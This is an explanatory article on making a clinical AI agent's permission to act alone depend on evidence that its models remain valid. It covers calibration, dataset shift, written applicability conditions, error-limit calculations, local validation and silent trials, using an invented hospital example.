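# Making an AI agent's permissions depend on whether its model is still valid for the current input

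## Permissions, prediction models and validity

An AI agent is software built around one or more AI models that takes actions as well as giving answers. It may look up a record, run another program, send a message or place an order. Whoever deploys the agent has to decide which actions it can take without asking a person first. Usually they decide once, after testing it under particular conditions, and the permission stays the same even when new kinds of users arrive, the right answers change or the supplier replaces the underlying model. The alternative is to let the agent act alone only where the evidence behind the permission applies, and only for as long as it does.

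Part of this problem is already familiar in medicine. Hospitals have long used statistical models to predict patients' risks, and some of those models became less accurate as patients and treatments changed. Statisticians have developed ways to measure that decline. Researchers have only recently begun applying these methods to agents, so far mostly in theory.

### What an agent may do

A permission lets an agent do something specific, such as call a tool, write to a record or send an order. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish an agent's capacity to act, which depends on its tools, from its autonomy, which they define as the extent to which it is designed to operate without user involvement. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little capacity to act and a lot of autonomy, while the reverse is true of an agent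 that has dozens of tools but checks with the user before using them. They also argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, since a very capable agent can still be required to ask before every step. If they are right, someone still has to decide how much an agent should do alone, even when it scores well on tests.

The permission level is what the agent may do without a person's approval. Such scales predate software agents; Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level one for undersea teleoperation, according to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). Most run from suggesting to acting alone, with a few levels between. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses four levels. At the first, the agent only suggests. At the second, it writes drafts that have no effect until a person signs them. At the third,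 it carries out bounded actions itself but needs explicit authorisation for the sensitive ones. At the fourth, it completes whole tasks without step-by-step approval. An agent can have different levels for different classes of request, acting alone on one and drafting for another, which makes it possible to match permission to evidence.

### An invented hospital

Suppose a hospital's agent handles 200 prescription renewals a day (all figures here are invented). Of these, 170 are familiar, meaning close to the cases on which the hospital tested the agent, and it gets 0.5% of them wrong. The other 30 are unfamiliar, and it gets 4% of those wrong. On average, the agent makes 0.85 errors a day on familiar cases and 1.2 on unfamiliar ones, for a total of 2.05, or just over 1% of all requests. The unfamiliar cases make up 15% of requests but account for about 59% of the errors.

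A wrong renewal costs $3,000 on average, including the harm and the work of correcting it, so an agent that handled every request alone would make errors costing about $6,150 a day. A clinician can review a request for $15 and catches 80% of wrong renewals. Whether review is worth the cost depends on the error rate, which differs by a factor of eight between the two groups, so the overall rate of 1% is not accurate for either group.

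One of the agent's tools is a model that predicts each patient's risk of an adverse drug event, meaning harm from a medicine. The agent consults it before renewing a prescription.

### What a prediction model gets right or wrong

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability of some event from facts about a patient, such as age, kidney function and current drugs. The two main aspects of its performance are discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who go on to have the event above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it (0.5 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect). Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*,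 point out that researchers assess calibration far less often than discrimination, even though a model can rank patients well and still overestimate every patient's risk.

Calibration has an average part and a spread part. Calibration-in-the-large compares the average predicted risk with the overall event rate. The calibration slope shows whether the predictions are spread out by the right amount. To get it, a statistician fits the line

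logit(observed risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and reads off b. The target is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones.

Suppose the invented hospital's model scores 1,000 patients, giving 800 of them a 5% risk and the other 200 a 30% risk. It therefore predicts 100 events. Here are three things that could happen.

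| Situation | Events among the 800 | Events among the 200 | Average risk, predicted and observed | Slope | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At validation | 40 | 60 | 10% and 10% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| Safer drugs come into use | 20 | 35 | 10% and 5.5% | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| The predictors lose force | 64 | 36 | 10% and 10% | 0.44 | 0.59 |

With safer drugs, the model ranks patients as well as before but predicts almost twice as many events as occur, a problem the AUC alone would not reveal. When the predictors become weaker, the average prediction is still exactly right, but the individual predictions are not. If the agent may renew alone whenever predicted risk is below 10%, the same 800 patients qualify in every row, but in the last row 64 of them come to harm instead of the 40 the hospital expected from validation.

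Real models show the same pattern. Van Calster and colleagues describe two cardiovascular models that had nearly identical AUCs when tested on 2 million British patients (0.771 for QRISK2-2011, 0.776 for NICE Framingham). QRISK2 was well calibrated, but the Framingham model overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold for treatment, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 and Framingham would select 206. A permission that depends on a threshold has the same problem, because miscalibration changes which cases cross the threshold.

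### Three ways to lose validity

The validated conditions are the patients or users, tasks, site, data, period and system version for which there is evidence that the agent performs well enough. That evidence can stop applying when the inputs, the relation between inputs and correct answers, or the system itself changes.

**The inputs change.** Different patients arrive, but the right answer for any given patient stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) defines it as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the distribution of outcomes given the inputs, P(Y|X), remains stable. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an urban hospital that acquires rural primary care practices. If a similar change raised the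 invented hospital's unfamiliar renewals from 30 to 60 a day, with the total still 200, wrong renewals would rise from 2.05 to 3.1 a day, even though the agent's error rates on familiar and unfamiliar cases would stay the same.

The relation between patients' data and the correct answer can change even when the patients look the same. This is usually called concept shift or concept drift. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of statins, which lower cholesterol. Once patients started taking them, older cardiovascular models no longer gave the right risks. For a renewal agent, a new guideline on a drug combination would cause this kind of shift overnight.

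**The system changes.** A supplier can release a new model version, or an engineer can edit the prompt (the standing instructions the model receives), replace a tool or alter a data feed. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, to make answers less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the code worse, and Anthropic removed it four days later. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that this was one of three changes behind the complaints, and that none of them altered the model's weights. Anthropic's evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems. A hospital that recorded only the model's name would have seen no change in its records.

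An update that improves a model's average performance can still cause new errors on cases a hospital had checked. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open-weight language models and counted "negative flips", cases that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. On one set of short programming problems, the old versions had between 121 and 296 correct answers, depending on the pair, and the new versions got 17 to 40 of those wrong. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and ran without extended reasoning, so the rates may not carry over to frontier systems, but those systems could also improve on average while making new errors. *Recursive Governance* (2026) notes that a supplier's release does not count as a change event inside the institution using the model, so ordinary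 change control would not catch it.

The three often occur together. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alert because it was giving false alarms. Finlayson and colleagues attribute this to the pandemic, which changed both who was in the hospital and how fever related to bacterial sepsis. Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026), in *AI agents in clinical practice*, report that alerts from Epic's sepsis model rose 43% across 24 hospitals within three weeks of the first COVID-19 case, while the number of patients in those hospitals fell 35%.

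### Two questions to keep apart

An organisation that wants an agent's permissions to depend on evidence has to keep checking whether each request falls within the validated conditions and whether the agent is still performing well across recent requests.

Whether an input falls within the model's conditions and whether the agent is still accurate overall are separate questions, and each needs its own check. A renewal for an unusual patient can fall outside the conditions even when the agent's overall record is excellent. After a change in guidelines, the agent can get more and more requests wrong even though they all look familiar. Input checks won't detect this because the inputs haven't changed. Detecting it takes outcomes, or at least a second opinion on what the correct answer was. A system change may not show up in the inputs or the outcomes for weeks, but a log of versions, prompts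 and tools would show it immediately.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for data in bulk. It proposes one hypothesis test for whether the data still come from the same distribution as before deployment (null hypothesis: p₀ = p₁), and another for whether performance M has dropped by more than a tolerance τ that the user sets in advance (null hypothesis: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ). A test on inputs alone can run on today's requests, but the performance test needs the correct answers, which are often late, expensive or missing.

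The size of a shift in the data is also a poor guide to how much harm it does. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* makes the general point that a large change in inputs can be benign or harmful. It is also hard to predict which changes a monitor will detect. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, ran a monitoring system on records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. When two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of troponin, a key heart test, the monitor found no shift. When the number of two other blood tests changed at another hospital, the monitor detected a shift, and the mortality model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12.

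### How much of this anyone has tried

Explicit schemes for tying an agent's authority to current evidence are very new. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes a scheme in which evidence supports a permission only if it is currently valid and applies to the present state of the system and its surroundings. A trading agent tested in calm markets would lose its authority to trade alone in a severe disruption, even though the agent itself had not changed. Shajari tested the scheme only in a simulated trading environment.

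Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, starts from the same gap and proposes mandatory checks that a good score elsewhere cannot offset. An agent preparing a medication order from an out-of-date medication list would have to refresh the list before continuing, however well it had done on benchmarks. In a test on constructed coding cases, a rule that added up risk signals was compared with the mandatory checks. With its published example settings, the rule let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked, but with settings tuned in hindsight it did as well as the checks. A model from another vendor then wrote 124 new cases without seeing the checks, and on these the checks let through 35 of 79 planted faults because none of them tested for those faults. This last result seems more important, because a rule for withdrawing permission can respond only to what somebody has thought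 to measure.

There is also little field evidence for the agents themselves. Xu, Li and colleagues classified healthcare studies and found that 103 relied mainly on benchmarks, 38 on simulations, 6 on pilot deployments and 6 on prospective studies in live care. Xu, Ko and Kvedar graded clinical agents on a four-step scale of evidence. Every agent in their table is on the bottom two steps, which rank below prospective studies of clinical impact. Both searches ended in October 2025, so newer trials may have strengthened the evidence somewhat.

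Medicine does not yet have a complete set of tools for monitoring AI either. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They call monitoring unsolved even for predictive models and do not cover language models. A prediction model produces a number that can be compared with what happened to the patient, but an agent produces a sequence of actions, and Xu, Ko and Kvedar found no standard tool for assessing bias in those. Prescription renewal is easier to check than many agent tasks because a pharmacist can often judge afterwards whether a given renewal was right, so an error rate means much the same thing as it does for a prediction model. An agent that manages a patient's diabetes over six months does not produce a single answer that can be checked this way.

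## Writing down the conditions in which the agent was validated

A hospital can check a renewal against the validated conditions only if someone has written those conditions down in enough detail for a computer to apply them. This record, called the applicability statement, also lists any known exclusions, such as pregnant patients or a drug the agent handled badly in testing. Clinical researchers already write down much of this information when they publish a prediction model.

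### What clinical researchers report

TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item checklist for researchers who publish a study of a prediction model. According to the *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024), they should describe the target population, the decision the model supports, its users, and the point in a patient's care at which they use it. They should also give the start and end dates of the data, the type of healthcare setting, the number and location of the centres, the eligibility criteria, including any age limits, and the number of missing values for each predictor. TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 extension for studies of large language models, adds details of the system, such as the model version and the prompts.

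Using those items, the invented hospital might write, "The agent was validated on adults aged 18 to 84 who were renewing one of 60 long-term medicines at our outpatient clinics from January to June 2026. Pregnant patients were excluded. The agent renews the prescription or refers it to a clinician."

The words "at our outpatient clinics" matter because patients at one hospital tend to resemble each other and get similar care, and a model's performance varies between hospitals. Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, note that people often apply models months or years after development, in new hospitals, or to children when the developers studied adults. Evidence for such a move comes from external validation, which tests a model on data from a place, time or population its developers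 did not use. A vendor that tests on a held-out random fifth of its own records has not done external validation, although Debray and colleagues say people often call it that.

They also think the word "validation" is misleading, because it suggests a yes or no answer when the study produces a measurement. So an applicability statement should give the measured performance and the number of cases behind it, as well as the limits. For example, "ages 18 to 84" could hide that only nine of the patients were over 80. Small numbers are common. In a review that Debray and colleagues cite, 79% of published validation studies of COVID-19 models had fewer than 100 events, which is below a commonly suggested minimum.

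Whoever adopts a model has to decide whether the published study applies to their own patients. Reviewers using PROBAST+AI, a 2025 tool for appraising prediction-model studies, judge this separately for the participants, the predictors and the outcome, and rate their concern about each as low, high or unclear. Suppose a vendor's study counted a renewal as wrong only when the patient came to harm, while the invented hospital also counts renewals that a pharmacist would have refused. A reviewer at the hospital might then accept the study's participants but not its outcome. Reviewers assess the study once, before adoption, so their ratings don't show whether a particular later patient is like the ones in the study.

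In 2020, researchers at Duke University proposed a shorter document for clinicians, a one-page "model facts" label. In their example, for a sepsis model, they warned against using the model in intensive care without further evaluation, because they had not trained or tested it there. An agent's permissions can use this kind of warning directly.

### The American rule, and its end

Since January 2025, a US federal rule called HTI-1 has required developers of certified health-record software to provide a label of this kind, with 31 "source attributes", for each predictive tool they supply as part of the software. *Decision support interventions* (2024), the official guide to this part of the rule, lists the attributes. They include the intended patients and users, whether the tool is meant to inform, augment or replace clinical management, and the inclusion and exclusion criteria behind the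 training data. Another attribute, "cautioned out-of-scope use", covers tasks, situations or populations for which the developer warns users against applying the tool. This may be the most useful field for setting permissions, because vendors have little reason to volunteer it.

The rule was weaker on evidence. For 11 of the 31 attributes, including all those on external validation and on performance in the hospital's own data, the software only had to indicate when the information was not available. A tool could therefore comply without any evidence from outside its developer's original data.

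Even this requirement is about to end. In October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, finalised a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule removes the attributes for predictive tools, along with developers' duties to manage those tools' risks and keep the information up to date. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, so the attributes are still mandatory in early December. The final rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, fewer than the 34 that ONC had proposed removing in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*.

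Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons for the removal. Clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and ONC regards the safety of algorithms as a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public commenters opposed the removal, and some argued that the label's real readers were hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams. Those commenters seem right about setting permissions, because whoever writes the agent's checks needs details that clinicians have little use for, such as the dates of the validation data.

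Hospitals can still require the attributes by contract, and Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring them again with every model update. A small hospital may struggle to get a large vendor to agree to this. The change makes no difference for many agents, because HTI-1 required nothing of a company that sold an agent separately from the record software.

### Two forms from engineering

Engineers who design automated vehicles write down an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which they designed the system to work. The industry standard SAE J3016 gives examples such as geography, time of day and road features. A driverless taxi's domain might be "mapped city streets, up to 45 miles an hour, no snow". Anyone can read and dispute such a list, and the car or its operator can check most entries against maps, sensors and weather reports. But an operational design domain describes what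 the designers intended, so a manufacturer could include heavy rain after testing the vehicle very little in it.

Toxicologists start from the data instead. They use models that predict a chemical's toxicity from its structure. Under principles that OECD member countries agreed in 2004, a model meant for regulatory use should have "a defined domain of applicability". This applicability domain is the range of chemicals for which the model gives reliable predictions, and modellers usually work it out from the chemicals they used to build the model. In the simplest version, they take the lowest and highest value of each property among those chemicals, and a new chemical is outside the domain if any of its properties falls beyond those limits.

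That method is known to miss untested combinations of properties. Suppose the set contains only small molecules that dissolve in fat and large ones that dissolve in water. A large molecule that dissolves in fat would pass on both size and solubility, although the set contains nothing like it. The invented hospital could make the same mistake if it tested the agent on many patients over 80 and many taking lithium, but none who were both. An 83-year-old on lithium would still pass the age and drug checks. Statistical tests of how closely a whole case resembles the tested ones can catch some of these combinations.

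A written list is still the better main form for a permission, because a pharmacist can more easily object to "ages 18 to 84" than to a distance in a space of 50 variables. But the hospital should do as the toxicologists do and list only what its test cases support. If the designers meant the agent for all adults but the oldest patient in the tests was 84, the listed age range should stop at 84.

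### Turning the statement into checks

Suppose a first draft of the hospital agent's conditions reads "adults with stable kidney function on common long-term medicines". A computer can't apply that until someone turns each phrase into a field that exists in some system, a test on that field, and an instruction for when the field is empty. "Common long-term medicines" becomes a list of drug codes. "Stable kidney function" requires at least a recent blood test on file, and perhaps a limit on how much the result has changed since the previous one.

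The table lists eight conditions for the invented agent. "Drafts only" means the agent prepares each renewal and a clinician has to sign it.

| Condition | Data source | Test for being inside | If the value is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Date of birth in the patient record | 18 to 84 on the day of the request | Clinician reviews this request |
| Drug | Drug code and dose on the prescription | On the list of 60 tested drugs, at a tested dose | Clinician reviews this request |
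| Recent blood test | Laboratory results | Kidney function result from the past 12 months | Clinician reviews this request and decides whether to order a test |
| Language | Patient's message | English, the only language in the test cases | Clinician reviews this request |
| Data feed | Time stamps on the medication and laboratory feeds | Both updated in the past 24 hours | Drafts only, for all requests, until the feeds recover |
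| Model version | Identifier that the supplier's system returns with each response | Same as the version tested | Drafts only, for all requests |
| Prompt version | Digital fingerprint of the prompt text | Same as the prompt tested | Drafts only, for all requests |
| Tool set | List of tools and their versions, including the adverse-event risk model | Same as the list tested | Drafts only, for all requests |

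The first four conditions concern a single patient, so if one is not met, one request goes to a clinician. The other four concern the system, so if one is not met, all 200 requests a day are affected. A request is within the validated conditions only if it meets all eight.

Some of these tests can miss changes. The hospital can fingerprint only the prompts it can see. When Anthropic changed the standing instructions inside Claude Code, a customer who fingerprinted its own prompt would have found no difference. A supplier might also change how it runs a model without changing the identifier, so the model version row depends partly on trusting the supplier, or on a contract that obliges it to announce changes.

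Other conditions have no matching field in the records. "The patient is clinically stable" might have to become "no hospital admission in the past 30 days", which the statement should label as a proxy. If a patient stops taking their tablets and tells no one, the records won't show it. It's better to list a condition like "the patient is taking the tablets" as unchecked than to leave it out, because a later reader may otherwise assume that some check covers it.

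Each added condition raises the rejection rate, the share of requests that the input check places outside the validated conditions. If each condition on individual requests turned away 2% of them, independently of the others, eight such conditions would turn away about 15% of requests and twenty about 33%. A condition is worth including if there is some reason to think the agent does worse when the condition isn't met, or if nobody tested the agent on requests that don't meet it.

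### Why unknown should count as outside

When a value is missing, the software can treat the request as inside the validated conditions, treat it as outside them, or fill in a guess. One reason to treat it as outside is that permission is based on evidence, and the hospital's evidence is about patients with a recent kidney test. If the hospital doesn't know whether a patient has had one, it can't tell whether the evidence applies.

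Values also tend to be missing for a reason. A patient with no recent blood test on file may be new to the hospital, get care elsewhere, or have stopped coming to appointments, and any of these could make a renewal riskier. Debray and colleagues list "informative missingness", where the absence of a value carries information about the patient, among the features of a large British primary-care database.

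To estimate what this default costs the invented hospital, suppose 10 of its 200 daily renewals have no recent blood test on file, and the hospital can't tell whether they are familiar or unfamiliar cases. Reviewing all ten costs $150, or $15 each. Reviewing a familiar case prevents an average of $12 in errors (0.5% × 80% × $3,000), for a net loss of $3. Reviewing an unfamiliar case prevents $96, for a net gain of $81. If all ten were familiar, the hospital would lose $30 a day by reviewing them, but if just one were unfamiliar, it would gain $54. The default breaks even when about 1 in 28 of these requests is unfamiliar, which seems a low threshold for patients with incomplete records.

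An unknown value at system level costs more. If the supplier's system stops returning a version identifier, all 200 requests go to clinicians, including 170 familiar ones that the agent would otherwise handle alone. Reviewing those 170 costs $2,550 and prevents $2,040 in errors, so the hospital loses $510 a day if the model has not changed. The real loss is probably larger, because clinicians reviewing 200 requests instead of 30 may catch fewer than 80% of the errors, and some patients will wait longer for their medicine.

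If an empty field always means extra work, staff will learn to fill it in. A clerk who enters "English" for every patient without asking removes both the unknown values and the protection they trigger. The hospital can look for this by tracking how often each field is empty, since a sudden fall to zero is suspicious. It can also fix whatever leaves the fields empty in the first place.

The default has one exception, for missing data that the validation covered. Under *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)*, researchers report how they handled missing values, for instance by filling in estimates. If the hospital's validation included enough patients without a recent blood test, handled the missing results as the live system does, and measured the error rate on those patients separately, then "no recent blood test" is itself a validated condition, and requests for such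 patients can count as inside the validated conditions.

### When nobody knows the training data

Toxicologists can define a model's applicability domain because they have the list of chemicals it was trained on. No hospital has an equivalent list for a general-purpose language model, so it is unclear which inputs would fall outside the domain of an agent built on one.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that developers train a foundation model in stages, typically on a huge body of general text, then on examples of instructions and responses, then on data such as people's preferences between answers. Each stage has its own distribution of data, so the same input can be familiar from one stage and unfamiliar from another. For example, a coding request in an odd format may be well within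 what the model learned from general text but outside what it learned about following instructions. Wang and colleagues call a distribution fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if there are only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset, and unobservable if there is no sample. The general-text stage is often partially observable or unobservable, especially for proprietary models, so methods that compare an input with training samples often lack a representative sample to use.

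The hospital can compare requests with its validation cases instead. In Wang and colleagues' terms, this set is fully observable as long as the hospital drew it fairly from its own patients, because the hospital has every case, the agent's answer and the correct answer. It is also a better reference than the training data. Twenty thousand checked renewals might justify letting the agent renew a drug alone, but finding the drug in the training data would not, because a model trained on thousands of pages about a drug may still renew it wrongly.

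This makes "outside" well defined but changes its meaning. A request now counts as outside when the hospital has no evidence of how the agent handles that kind of case, even though the agent may handle it well. Some reviews will therefore be unnecessary, and the only sound way to reduce them is to test more kinds of cases. The hospital also can't tell from the training data what a new model version will do differently, so the statement has to name a version and needs fresh evidence when the version changes.

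Wang and colleagues also argue that no method whose coverage is fixed at design time can cover a real deployment, since nobody can list in advance all the ways in which inputs may change. This matters less for permissions, because the applicability statement only has to cover the requests that the agent handles alone, and a clinician can take the rest.

The eight checks in the table can miss a request that differs in a way nobody listed. An ordinary prediction model with twelve predictors ignores everything else about the patient, which limits how its input can be unusual, but a language model reads the patient's whole message. If the message mentions that the patient has been cutting the tablets in half, or includes a letter pasted from another hospital, all eight checks would still pass, and the extra text could change what the agent does. Wang and colleagues warn that such failures often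 go unnoticed because the model gives a fluent wrong answer when it should have declined. They propose that the system look for signs that it is handling an input poorly. That could help, but their paper is a position paper, and a hospital would need separate evidence that the signs are reliable.

The hospital can also shrink the gap by giving the agent less to read. If patients request renewals on a form with fixed fields, and any request with a free-text comment goes to a clinician, the listed conditions describe most of what the agent receives. But clinicians then have more requests to review, and the agent does less reading of free text, which language models do better than older software.

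## Setting an error limit and validating the agent on site

An applicability statement records where the hospital has tested the agent. Whether the agent did well enough in those tests to act alone depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much effort a review would take. Once the hospital has worked out the highest error rate it can accept, it needs enough checked cases of its own to show that the agent's error rate is below that limit.

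### The error limit

Let p be the agent's error rate on some class of request, H the average cost of an error, C the cost of a review and s the share of errors that review catches. If the agent acts alone, a request costs p × H on average. If a clinician reviews it first, it costs C for the review plus p × (1 − s) × H for the errors the clinician misses. Acting alone is cheaper when

p × H < C + p × (1 − s) × H,

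which simplifies to

p < C / (s × H).

The right-hand side is the error limit. For the invented hospital, it is 15 / (0.8 × 3,000), or 0.625%. The error rate for familiar renewals is 0.5%, which is below the limit, and the rate for unfamiliar ones is 4%, which is far above it.

Reviewing all 200 requests would cut the daily cost from $6,150 to $4,230, and reviewing only the 30 unfamiliar ones would cut it to $3,720. A hospital that knew only the overall error rate of about 1% would review everything and spend $510 a day more than necessary.

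*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) recommends the same kind of split, in which a clinical system acts only where it can meet a target risk and otherwise defers. Under this approach, 99% accuracy on a fifth of the tasks is better than 80% on four fifths. The survey leaves the target open, and the formula is one way to set it. Even 99% accuracy would be too low for the invented hospital, where the error limit is 0.625%.

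The limit is sensitive to its inputs, and H is usually the hardest to estimate because a few very serious errors can make up most of the average. If a wrong renewal cost $3,750 instead of $3,000, the limit would be exactly 0.5% and the hospital would gain nothing by letting the agent handle familiar cases alone. Using an average also treats one death as equivalent to many small inconveniences, which a hospital may reasonably refuse to do. The formula omits the costs of delays and of correct renewals that a reviewer wrongly changes. Adding these to C, where they belong, raises the limit. Other kinds of action have different costs, so they need their own limits.

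### Why results from elsewhere are not enough

Suppose the agent's vendor has a study from another hospital showing an error rate well under 0.625%. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that a study like this describes one place at one time. Patients and measurement methods differ between hospitals and change over the years.

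A model's error can vary greatly between sites. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting death from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On average, 0.65 patients died for every death the model predicted. The 95% prediction interval, the range where a new group's ratio would probably fall, ran from 0.23 to 1.89. A hospital adopting the model could therefore have seen anywhere from about a quarter of the predicted deaths to almost twice the predicted number.

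Differences in measurement are harder to notice. A model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays had an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures, matched on age, pain and similar factors as well as the type of scanner and the priority of the X-ray, the AUC fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. A model can also become less accurate over time. In a British and Irish study of heart surgery, the EuroSCORE model predicted 5.6% mortality when the actual figure was 4.1%. Ten years later, it predicted 7.6% when the actual figure was 2.8%.

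A model that is accurate on average across many sites can still be inaccurate at a new one. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) discusses a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg. Across 12 studies, the model predicted an average of 1.02 cases for every case that occurred, close to the ideal of 1, but the prediction interval for this ratio in a new population was 0.38 to 2.72.

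Some evidence from one site does apply at others, though. Austin, van Klaveren and colleagues (2017), in *Validation of prediction models*, studied 14,857 heart failure patients at 90 hospitals in Ontario. For patients with the same characteristics, the risk of dying within a year ranged from about 17% to 29% across most of the hospitals, but the effect of each risk factor hardly varied. A hospital using such a model from elsewhere might only need to correct the average risk it predicts. However, all 90 hospitals were in one province, and the researchers warn that their tests may have been too weak to detect some differences.

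Youssef, Pencina and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023). They propose that each hospital test a model on its own data before using it and at intervals afterward. They argue that researchers often choose external datasets because the data is available, and that a model that uses facts about how a hospital works shouldn't be expected to perform equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. Local tests can also measure things that depend on the staff, such as whether the model disrupts their work.

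There is a strong case for local testing, but a weaker one for dropping external validation. A hospital choosing between vendors needs some evidence before it installs anything, and *From bedside to bench* calls external validation essential for any tool meant for use outside the setting where it was developed. Small hospitals may also have too few cases to test a model themselves. At an error rate of 0.5%, even the invented hospital would need 20,000 familiar renewals to see 100 errors, the commonly suggested minimum for a validation study. Repeating the tests gets harder once staff use the model, because staff may prevent the events it predicts, which makes correct predictions look wrong.

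*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* suggests matching validation to the intended use. Local data may be enough for a tool that one hospital builds for itself, while a tool meant for many hospitals needs evidence from several. This seems right for agents too. A hospital can use the vendor's studies to help decide whether a trial is worthwhile, but it should base the agent's permissions on its own results.

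### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic, a large vendor of hospital record software, sells a model that, every 15 minutes, scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it by 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

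The AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model gave alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It detected the other 843, so about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly with antibiotics, which was the researchers' measure of what the model added to ordinary care.

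Part of the disagreement with Epic was about what counts as sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but calls its definition of sepsis, which used billing codes alone, imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024) reports a later finding that the model looks accurate if the test includes predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. By then a clinician already suspects sepsis, so the prediction is of little use.

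In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune to their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested tuned versions on 227,091 visits and admissions at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version did better than the old one at every site. But the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so Michigan would have missed many more patients using Emory's threshold. Even at the locally chosen thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

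A model's measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers evaluate it per patient or per prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version, without local tuning, at three hospitals near Boston. When they took each patient's highest score, using only the last eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, the AUC was 0.86 and there were about 6 false alerts for every true one. When they evaluated the predictions hour by hour, as a clinician would see them, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Per-patient evaluation could similarly overstate the accuracy of an agent that makes many decisions about one patient, so a hospital that grants permission per action should count errors per action.

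### From shadow mode to acting alone

The safest way to collect local evidence is shadow mode, in which the agent runs on real requests but its outputs have no effect. Medical researchers usually call this a silent trial. For an agent, shadow mode also requires blocking its tools from changing anything. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) rules out external writes and irreversible actions at this stage, and recommends using it to measure how often real inputs fall outside the expected range. For the invented hospital, this measure would be the rejection rate, which would show whether 15% of requests really are unfamiliar.

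A silent trial in Toronto shows how much a model's performance can drop between development and use. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model built to predict from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, its AUC was 0.90. In the silent trial, on 523 new kidneys, the AUC was 0.50 and the model flagged every kidney as obstructed. The new patients were younger and had more obstructed right kidneys, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the image file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85. The team then retrained the model. Because they had used the first set of new patients to make the repair, they tested the retrained model on a second set, where the AUC was 0.91.

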